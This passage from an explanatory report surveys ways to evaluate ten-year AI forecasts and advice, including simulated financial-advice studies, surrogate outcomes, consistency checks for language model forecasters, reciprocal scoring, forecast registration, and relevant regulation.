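Simulation lets researchers study a lifetime of advice in a few days. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending, saving and investing. They then built an economic model of people's lives with realistic wages, job losses, taxes, investment returns and deaths. At each age, they matched every simulated person with a request from a similar real person, replaced the financial details with the simulated person's own, and sent the edited request to GPT-5.2. A second language model turned the answer into amounts to save and invest, which the simulated person then saved and invested for that year.

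Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and they mostly invested in diversified funds, with a smaller share in stocks after age 45. This is closer to what economic theory recommends than what most survey respondents did. But the advice also led the simulated people to cut spending sharply after a job loss, even when they had enough savings to avoid it, and to spend too little in retirement. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

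The method can also reveal small biases that add up over a lifetime. Simulated people had about 5% more wealth at age 60 when their requests came from men than when they came from women. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added labels such as "I am a man". About a third of the gender gap in recommended investment in diversified stock funds came from the label alone, and the rest came from differences in what men and women wrote. This part is an experiment on the model, so its result doesn't depend on assumptions about future wages or investment returns.

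The wealth figures depend on such assumptions and on people following the advice every year. They have not been confirmed with real people's savings. If future stock returns are much lower than past ones, the advice could leave people worse off than in the simulation.

Simulations of health are harder to trust because there is no agreed set of rules for how a body responds to treatment. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, reviewed AI systems that simulate how patients change over time, including some that do so under different treatments. Only 14 studies met their strict definition, and most work in the field used old records, covered a single task or hadn't reached patients. They warn that a simulated future can look plausible without being medically valid. Delphi-2M can simulate the next 20 years for a smoker and for an otherwise identical non-smoker,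 but the difference between the two may not be what the smoker would gain by quitting, because the people the model learned from differed in many other ways too.

### Expert ratings

Experts can judge advice as soon as an assistant gives it. In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) proposes doing this with scripted cases that unfold in stages. A panel of specialists, ethicists and people affected by the decision agrees beforehand on which answers are acceptable at each stage. Three raters then score the assistant from 0 to 4 on each of seven criteria. The test also checks whether the assistant changes its advice when important new information arrives, such as an audit that reveals a new risk, and keeps it when the user only becomes more insistent.

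Later events can't lower the score of advice that was reasonable at the time. That is a fair way to judge a decision, since a good one can turn out badly by chance, but it means that a high score isn't evidence of better outcomes. If experts share a mistaken belief, they will also give high ratings to advice that repeats it.

Piran leaves open whether the scores predict real results. It proposes a study to test whether adding the scores to a measure of general ability improves predictions of how well a model's decisions turn out. In a simplified simulation, such a study had a 74% chance of detecting a modest improvement with twelve families of models, but only a 51% chance with eight.

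## Checks that can be made before the ten years are up

Expert ratings can't replace real outcomes, but some outcomes occur long before the ten years are up. Some people who receive a ten-year prediction in December 2026 will have a heart attack in 2027 or 2028. Researchers can use these early events as a first test of the system if it also gives risks for one, two and five years.

### Counting the first events

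Suppose 10,000 people each receive a ten-year forecast of 10%, and nobody dies of anything else. The hazard is the yearly rate at which people who haven't yet had a heart attack have one. If it stays constant at *h*, the risk after *t* years is

1 − e^(−*ht*)

If the hazard is constant, a ten-year risk of 10% corresponds to a hazard of about 1.05% a year. The table compares the number of heart attacks this model predicts with the number expected if the true hazard were 30% lower. The last column is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the predicted number, which measures how much that number would vary by chance.

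| Years since the forecast | Predicted heart attacks | If the hazard is 30% lower | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 73 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 208 | 146 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 513 | 362 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 711 | 9.6 |

Chance would produce the two-year gap less than once in 10,000 tests, so researchers would know by the end of 2028 that something was wrong, but not what. The forecasts may have been too high from the start, or people may have lowered their risk by starting a statin.

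Early counts mostly reveal large errors in large groups. With 1,000 people instead of 10,000, or with a hazard only 10% below the forecast, the two-year gap would be 1.4 standard deviations. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Testing the running total every year at the usual 5% level will wrongly flag a perfect model about 19% of the time over ten years, so yearly checks need a stricter threshold.

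A check after two years needs a two-year risk from the model, because that risk usually isn't a fifth of the ten-year risk. If the hazard starts 30% below its ten-year average and rises with age, a ten-year forecast of 10% could be exactly right even though only 146 of 10,000 people had a heart attack in the first two years. For the American PREVENT equations, Neuen and colleagues have created scaling factors that give risks for one to nine years.

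A model can also predict accurately for several years and then become inaccurate. Suppose the hazard matches the forecast for five years and then halves because of a new drug. There would be 208 heart attacks after two years and 513 after five, as predicted, but only 760 after ten. If instead the model had underestimated the effect of ageing and the hazard doubled after year five, there would be 1,462 after ten. In both cases, the model would pass every check until the end of 2031, but the final observed-to-expected ratios would be 0.76 and 1.46.

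### Early measurements in place of late outcomes

Cholesterol and blood pressure can change years before a heart attack. Researchers use early measurements like these, called surrogate outcomes, in place of the later event, mostly to estimate the effect of a treatment or advice.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard condition for a valid surrogate in 1989. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must carry no further information about the outcome:

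P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

If cholesterol meets this condition as a surrogate for a statin's effect on heart attacks, then among people with the same cholesterol after a year, those who took the statin have the same risk of a heart attack as those who didn't. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits the condition into two requirements. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and no hidden factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome.

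A single measurement rarely captures the whole effect. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang therefore combine many early measurements into a surrogate index, in four steps:

1. Run a trial and take the early measurements in both groups.
2. Find older records that contain the same measurements and the long-term outcome.
3. Use the records to build a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measurements and people's starting characteristics.
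4. Apply that model to everyone in the trial, and compare the average prediction in the two groups.

Suppose a trial gives an assistant's health advice to a random half of its participants. In old records, the ten-year risk of a heart attack is 8% for people with low cholesterol and 14% for people with high cholesterol. After a year, 60% of the advice group and 40% of the control group have low cholesterol. The average predicted ten-year risk is therefore 10.4% in the advice group and 11.6% in the control group, so the advice seems to lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points. The trial would need about 10,700 people in each group and ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in actual heart attacks. It would need about 95 people in each group and one year to have the same chance of detecting the difference in cholesterol.

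That saving depends on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out. The treated and untreated people in the trial must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must meet Prentice's condition. The link between the early measurements and the outcome must also be the same in the trial as in the old records. For a ten-year outcome, this means that people with low cholesterol in 2016 must have had the same risk over the next ten years as people with low cholesterol in 2026 will have. Population shift can make this last assumption false, and no early measurement can rule that out.

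Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California with nine years of follow-up. The index recovered the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years from only the first 18 months of employment data, with standard errors 35% smaller. This was a favourable case, because the early measurement and the final outcome were both employment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, from the second month on, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from the real effect on 18-month revenue.

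The drug torcetrapib shows how a plausible surrogate can fail. In a trial of about 15,000 patients, it raised HDL ("good") cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol by 25% within a year. People with such levels normally have fewer heart attacks, so an index based on cholesterol would have predicted a large benefit. Instead, cardiovascular events rose by 25% and deaths by 58%, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so part of its effect did not come through cholesterol. And high HDL may mostly be a sign of good health, in which case raising it with a drug does little. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases like this, where the early measure improves and the long-term outcome gets worse.

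Companies often use a cruder method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a measure from the short-run effect on the same measure, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. This method would have failed in the Swiss trial of refugee placement, where almost none of the three-year gain appeared in the first year.

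Surrogates are less useful for checking a forecast than for checking advice, because a surrogate index is itself a long-range prediction from old records. If it differs from the AI's forecast, either one could be wrong. For a model like Delphi-2M, which simulates people's medical futures, a better early test is to compare the number of diagnoses that usually come before a heart attack with the number in the simulations. If far more people develop diabetes by 2028 than the model simulated, its heart attack forecasts for 2036 are probably too low as well.

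### Contradictions among a model's own forecasts

Some errors can be found before the outcomes are known. If an assistant gives a woman a 12% risk of a heart attack within ten years and a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke over the same period, at least one number must be wrong, because the second risk includes the first. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten rules of this kind to test language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The table applies four of them to health.

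| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The risks of an event and of its absence add up to 100% | Heart attack 12%, no heart attack 78% |
| Consequence | An event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it | Heart attack 12%, heart attack or stroke 10% |
| Conditional | P(diabetes) × P(heart attack if diabetes) = P(both) | 20%, 25% and 9% (should be 5%) |
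| Expected evidence | The overall risk is the weighted average of the risks with and without diabetes | 25% with, 15% without, 12% overall |

Small contradictions are normal, since a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. To measure how serious a contradiction is, Paleka and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a clever bettor could make whatever happened. For the negation check, with *p* for the event and *q* for its absence, the guaranteed profit is

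−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing. The 12% and 78% in the table give 0.018, and 2% and 88% give 0.045. The same ten-point discrepancy therefore gives a larger value when the event is rare, which suits health forecasts, where the difference between 2% and 12% matters more than that between 50% and 60%.

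Paleka and colleagues tested eight models on questions from forecasting sites and on questions written from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training cutoffs. Because the outcomes were already known, the researchers could measure how closely self-contradiction correlated with Brier score across the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that models that contradict themselves more always forecast worse.

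| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check worked best, perhaps because it is hard to pass without some understanding of how events are connected. The negation check was useless on the news questions. Every correlation is partly due to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. But a model's error rate on a general knowledge test tracked its accuracy less closely than the conditional check did, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The evidence comes from a few models, all now old, and from events at most a few months away. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will test consistency over a longer period.

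Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers until they no longer contradict each other. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) did improve both, by examining the model's reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts instead of just changing the numbers. Developers can also train models directly for coherence, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes, and the more they do so, the weaker a good result on these checks will be as evidence of accuracy.

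A perfectly consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. One that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and expected-evidence checks, though it fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%. More realistically, a model trained on records from the 1990s could estimate everyone's risk at twice its true level without contradicting itself. Delphi-2M passes nearly all of these checks automatically, because it calculates each ten-year probability as a share of the same set of simulated futures. The checks are therefore mainly useful for testing assistants that answer each question separately.

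Another check is to compare forecasts made for the same people at different dates. In the example of 10,000 people with a 10% risk, 208 should have had a heart attack after two years. For the original forecast to be right, the other 9,792 must have an average risk of about 8.1% over the remaining eight years. If the same system is run on their updated records in 2028 and predicts an average risk of 10% for those eight years, either something important has changed since 2026 or one set of forecasts is wrong.

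### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters when the answers to their questions will arrive too late or never. The method divides forecasters with good track records into two groups and gives prizes to those who come closest to predicting the other group's median forecast.

In theory, a forecaster who expects the others to work hard and answer honestly does best by working out the truth. But everyone could also win by agreeing on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people predicting deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three would earn the prize if they all said zero, all said 100 million after a quick search, or all said 500 million after careful modelling. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the careful work, and that careful work leads to the same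 answer, only the modelled answer earns the prize.

Karger and colleagues list four ways this can go wrong:

- Forecasters may expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias.
- They may ignore something that they alone have noticed, because the others won't have taken it into account.
- They may make little effort.
- They may secretly coordinate with a friend in the other group.

Their remedy for the second problem is to use a large group. If each member has a 10% chance of noticing an important detail, the chance that a group of 50 misses it is only 0.5%. Medical panels are much smaller, and with five doctors the chance is 59%. A doctor who spots something unusual in a patient's file would therefore often score better by leaving it out.

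Rewarding people for matching a panel of top forecasters did well in a randomised test with 1,284 people and ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. People rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the real outcome, and more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which used their full range of estimates, they did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching the real outcome. All the outcomes were known within a month, so the test couldn't show whether the method works over ten years.

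Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. When it is used on AI forecasts about individuals, the main danger is that all the forecasters make the same mistake. It would have given high marks to the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose predictions were closer to each other than to the real outcomes. Predictions from language models trained on much the same text may be even more alike. The method can encourage careful work from a varied panel of people, but it can't show that a predicted risk of 12% is calibrated.

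### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

If the most accurate forecasters at one year were also the most accurate at ten, short tests would be enough to choose a system. The longest test of this with human forecasters used predictions about countries. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years and, in 1997, how likely borders were to change. The table gives the AUCs from the team's later commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*.

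| | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The group that made better forecasts about nuclear weapons at five years was still better at 25, and its lead had grown. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes at any horizon, and everyone's accuracy fell faster than it did for nuclear weapons. One explanation in the commentary is that a country needs a few well-understood things to build a bomb, such as the technology and a strong enough motive, while borders change for many local reasons. Type 2 diabetes is more like the nuclear case because it develops slowly and measurably.

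The results are encouraging but rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance, and participants spent about a minute on each country. The researchers themselves warn against drawing sweeping conclusions.

They also checked how people extend a short-term risk over a longer period. If the risk is *f* in each period and doesn't change, the risk over *T* periods is

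1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

So a 6% risk over five years becomes 11.6% over ten. When forecasters gave a five-year risk of 10% or more, they mostly raised it by less than this formula requires. Anyone can look for the same mistake in an assistant's answers. If it gives 6% for five years and 7% for ten, someone who gets through the first five years has only a 1.1% risk in the next five. That is implausible for a heart attack, because the risk rises with age.

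A newer study of human forecasters is less encouraging. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and top forecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The first 38 of 172 questions have now resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on them and how large they thought the risks by 2100 were. A good short-range record therefore didn't help to settle the disagreement about those risks. Short-range accuracy may still be useful, because nobody knows yet whose long-range forecasts are right. More questions resolve in 2030.

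Among language models, the ranking by accuracy can reverse as the forecast period gets longer. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about 28 models on a simulated strategy game, artificial epidemics and real data such as American measles cases from 1928 to 1962. The models gave a range of possible values for each future date instead of a single probability. More capable models tended to make better measles forecasts two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

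The cause was growth that speeds up and then stops. More capable models extrapolated the acceleration, so the top of their range was far too high once the epidemic peaked. They did better when steady growth was followed by a similar drop, and better or no worse when the researchers scored only a yes-or-no question, such as whether a value would pass a threshold. The finding therefore doesn't transfer directly to predicting heart attacks, because a heart attack is a yes-or-no outcome and the risk rises fairly steadily with age. It is more relevant to forecasts of amounts that can grow quickly and then collapse, such as the value of someone's investments.

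Forecasts of company accounts show a milder reversal in which model does better as the horizon lengthens. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) compares a new model, Forma, with a set of decision trees. The trees explained slightly more of the variation one period ahead (32.6% against 32.1%), but Forma explained more at every longer horizon, including 19.7% against 13.3% at 20 periods. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), some language models beat a prediction market when the outcome was further off, but the market was better in the last hours before the outcome.

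Unlike these studies, Aladynoulli's results are about individual people, and they support the same conclusion. At one year, it ranked people slightly better for Crohn's disease than for cardiovascular disease, but at ten years it did much worse for Crohn's. Anyone who chooses a system for ten-year forecasts by its one-year scores could easily pick the wrong one.

### Registering a forecast

Since no early check is sufficient, someone has to store today's forecasts in a form that researchers can score in 2036. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that examined many old long-range forecasts, found that they were frequently worded too vaguely to judge. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody still measures the relevant quantity when it comes due.

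A registered forecast is one that someone stores unaltered, with its date and model version, before the outcome is known. Costa lists what a dated forecast of AI progress should report, including the exact model, its tools and its computing budget. Hou, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Oriented World Model*, a proposal for AI systems that follow a person over time, add that a fair reconstruction of an old forecast needs the information available on that date. Adapted to a ten-year health forecast, the record should contain:

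- the event, its exact definition, the final date, and how deaths from other causes count;
- the risks at one, two, five and ten years;
- everything the system received about the person, with later corrections in a separate file;
- the full prompt, including standing instructions, settings and any search results;
- the model version, and every answer if the forecast is an average of several;
- the treatment assumption, such as "no statin for ten years" or "whatever care people usually receive";
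- the plan for scoring, including which people and measures it will cover.

The treatment assumption is easy to forget. Hou and colleagues distinguish a forecast that assumes a particular choice by the person from one that also has to predict the choice. If the kind of forecast isn't recorded for the woman with a 12% risk, nobody in 2036 will know whether her starting a statin in 2028 was consistent with what the forecast assumed.

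Health records are private, so the developer can't publish them. It can instead publish a hash, a short code that a program computes from the file of records and that changes if anyone alters even one character. In 2036, an auditor with access to the file can recompute the code and confirm that nothing has changed. The developer also has to register every forecast in the study from the start. Otherwise it could register several sets of forecasts and later reveal only the best one.

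Researchers studying a commercial assistant have to ask it all their questions before the company retires the model. These include follow-up questions they might want to ask later, such as what a person's risk would be with and without a statin, or the questions needed for consistency checks.

Stored inputs also make it possible to test a successor. Suppose 10,000 people receive an average forecast of 3% for three years and 12% for ten years in December 2026, and exactly 3% have a heart attack by December 2029. A new model then comes out. Researchers give it the same inputs from 2026, tell it that the other 9,700 people haven't had a heart attack, and ask for their risk over the remaining seven years. The old forecast for that period is

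(12% − 3%) / (100% − 3%) = 9.3%

which amounts to 900 heart attacks. If the new model's average is 7%, it predicts 679. Should 690 happen by December 2036, the observed-to-expected ratios will be 0.77 for the old model and 1.02 for the new one. Because both used the same information about each person, the difference comes from the models and not from fresher measurements. The comparison has to leave out the first three years, since the new model's training data may reveal how they turned out.

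This calculation works only if the old model also gave a three-year risk, or enough other risks to estimate one. Researchers could also run a second version that gives the new model people's records as of 2029. This would show how well the new model does in normal use, while the first version shows whether the model itself has improved. Hou and colleagues propose a similar comparison between a model that keeps learning about a person and a frozen copy, but their framework hasn't been tried on real people.

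### What reporting standards and regulators require

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist of 27 items, lists what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. They have to define the outcome and its time horizon and state when follow-up ended. A reader can then see if a study tested a ten-year model over only five years, but the checklist doesn't require the researchers to follow people for another five.

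PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge how trustworthy a prediction model study is. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Like the original PROBAST of 2019, it covers whether the time between the measurements and the outcome was appropriate. A reviewer could therefore mark down a ten-year model that was tested over only two years, though the poor rating wouldn't require anyone to extend the study.

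In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order manufacturers to monitor certain higher-risk devices after they go on sale. Such orders are normally limited to 36 months, and a longer period requires the manufacturer's agreement or a dispute procedure. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can also get advance approval for planned updates to an AI device if it explains how it will test each one. Registered inputs would suit those tests, but the guidance doesn't require ten years of outcomes. These rules don't always cover software that only supports a doctor's decision, or a general assistant whose developer doesn't offer it for medical use.

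The European Union's medical device rules cover software that predicts disease, and they require manufacturers to collect data on how the software performs throughout its lifetime. The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty for high-risk AI systems, but that duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. Neither law requires manufacturers to follow each person until the ten years are up. If a company withdraws a model after two years, its duty to collect data may end before the model's predictions can be checked.

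The AI Act's rules on record-keeping have the same gap. A provider must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the minimum for its automatic logs is six months. Unless another law requires more, a company could comply and still delete every individual forecast more than nine years before anyone could score it.
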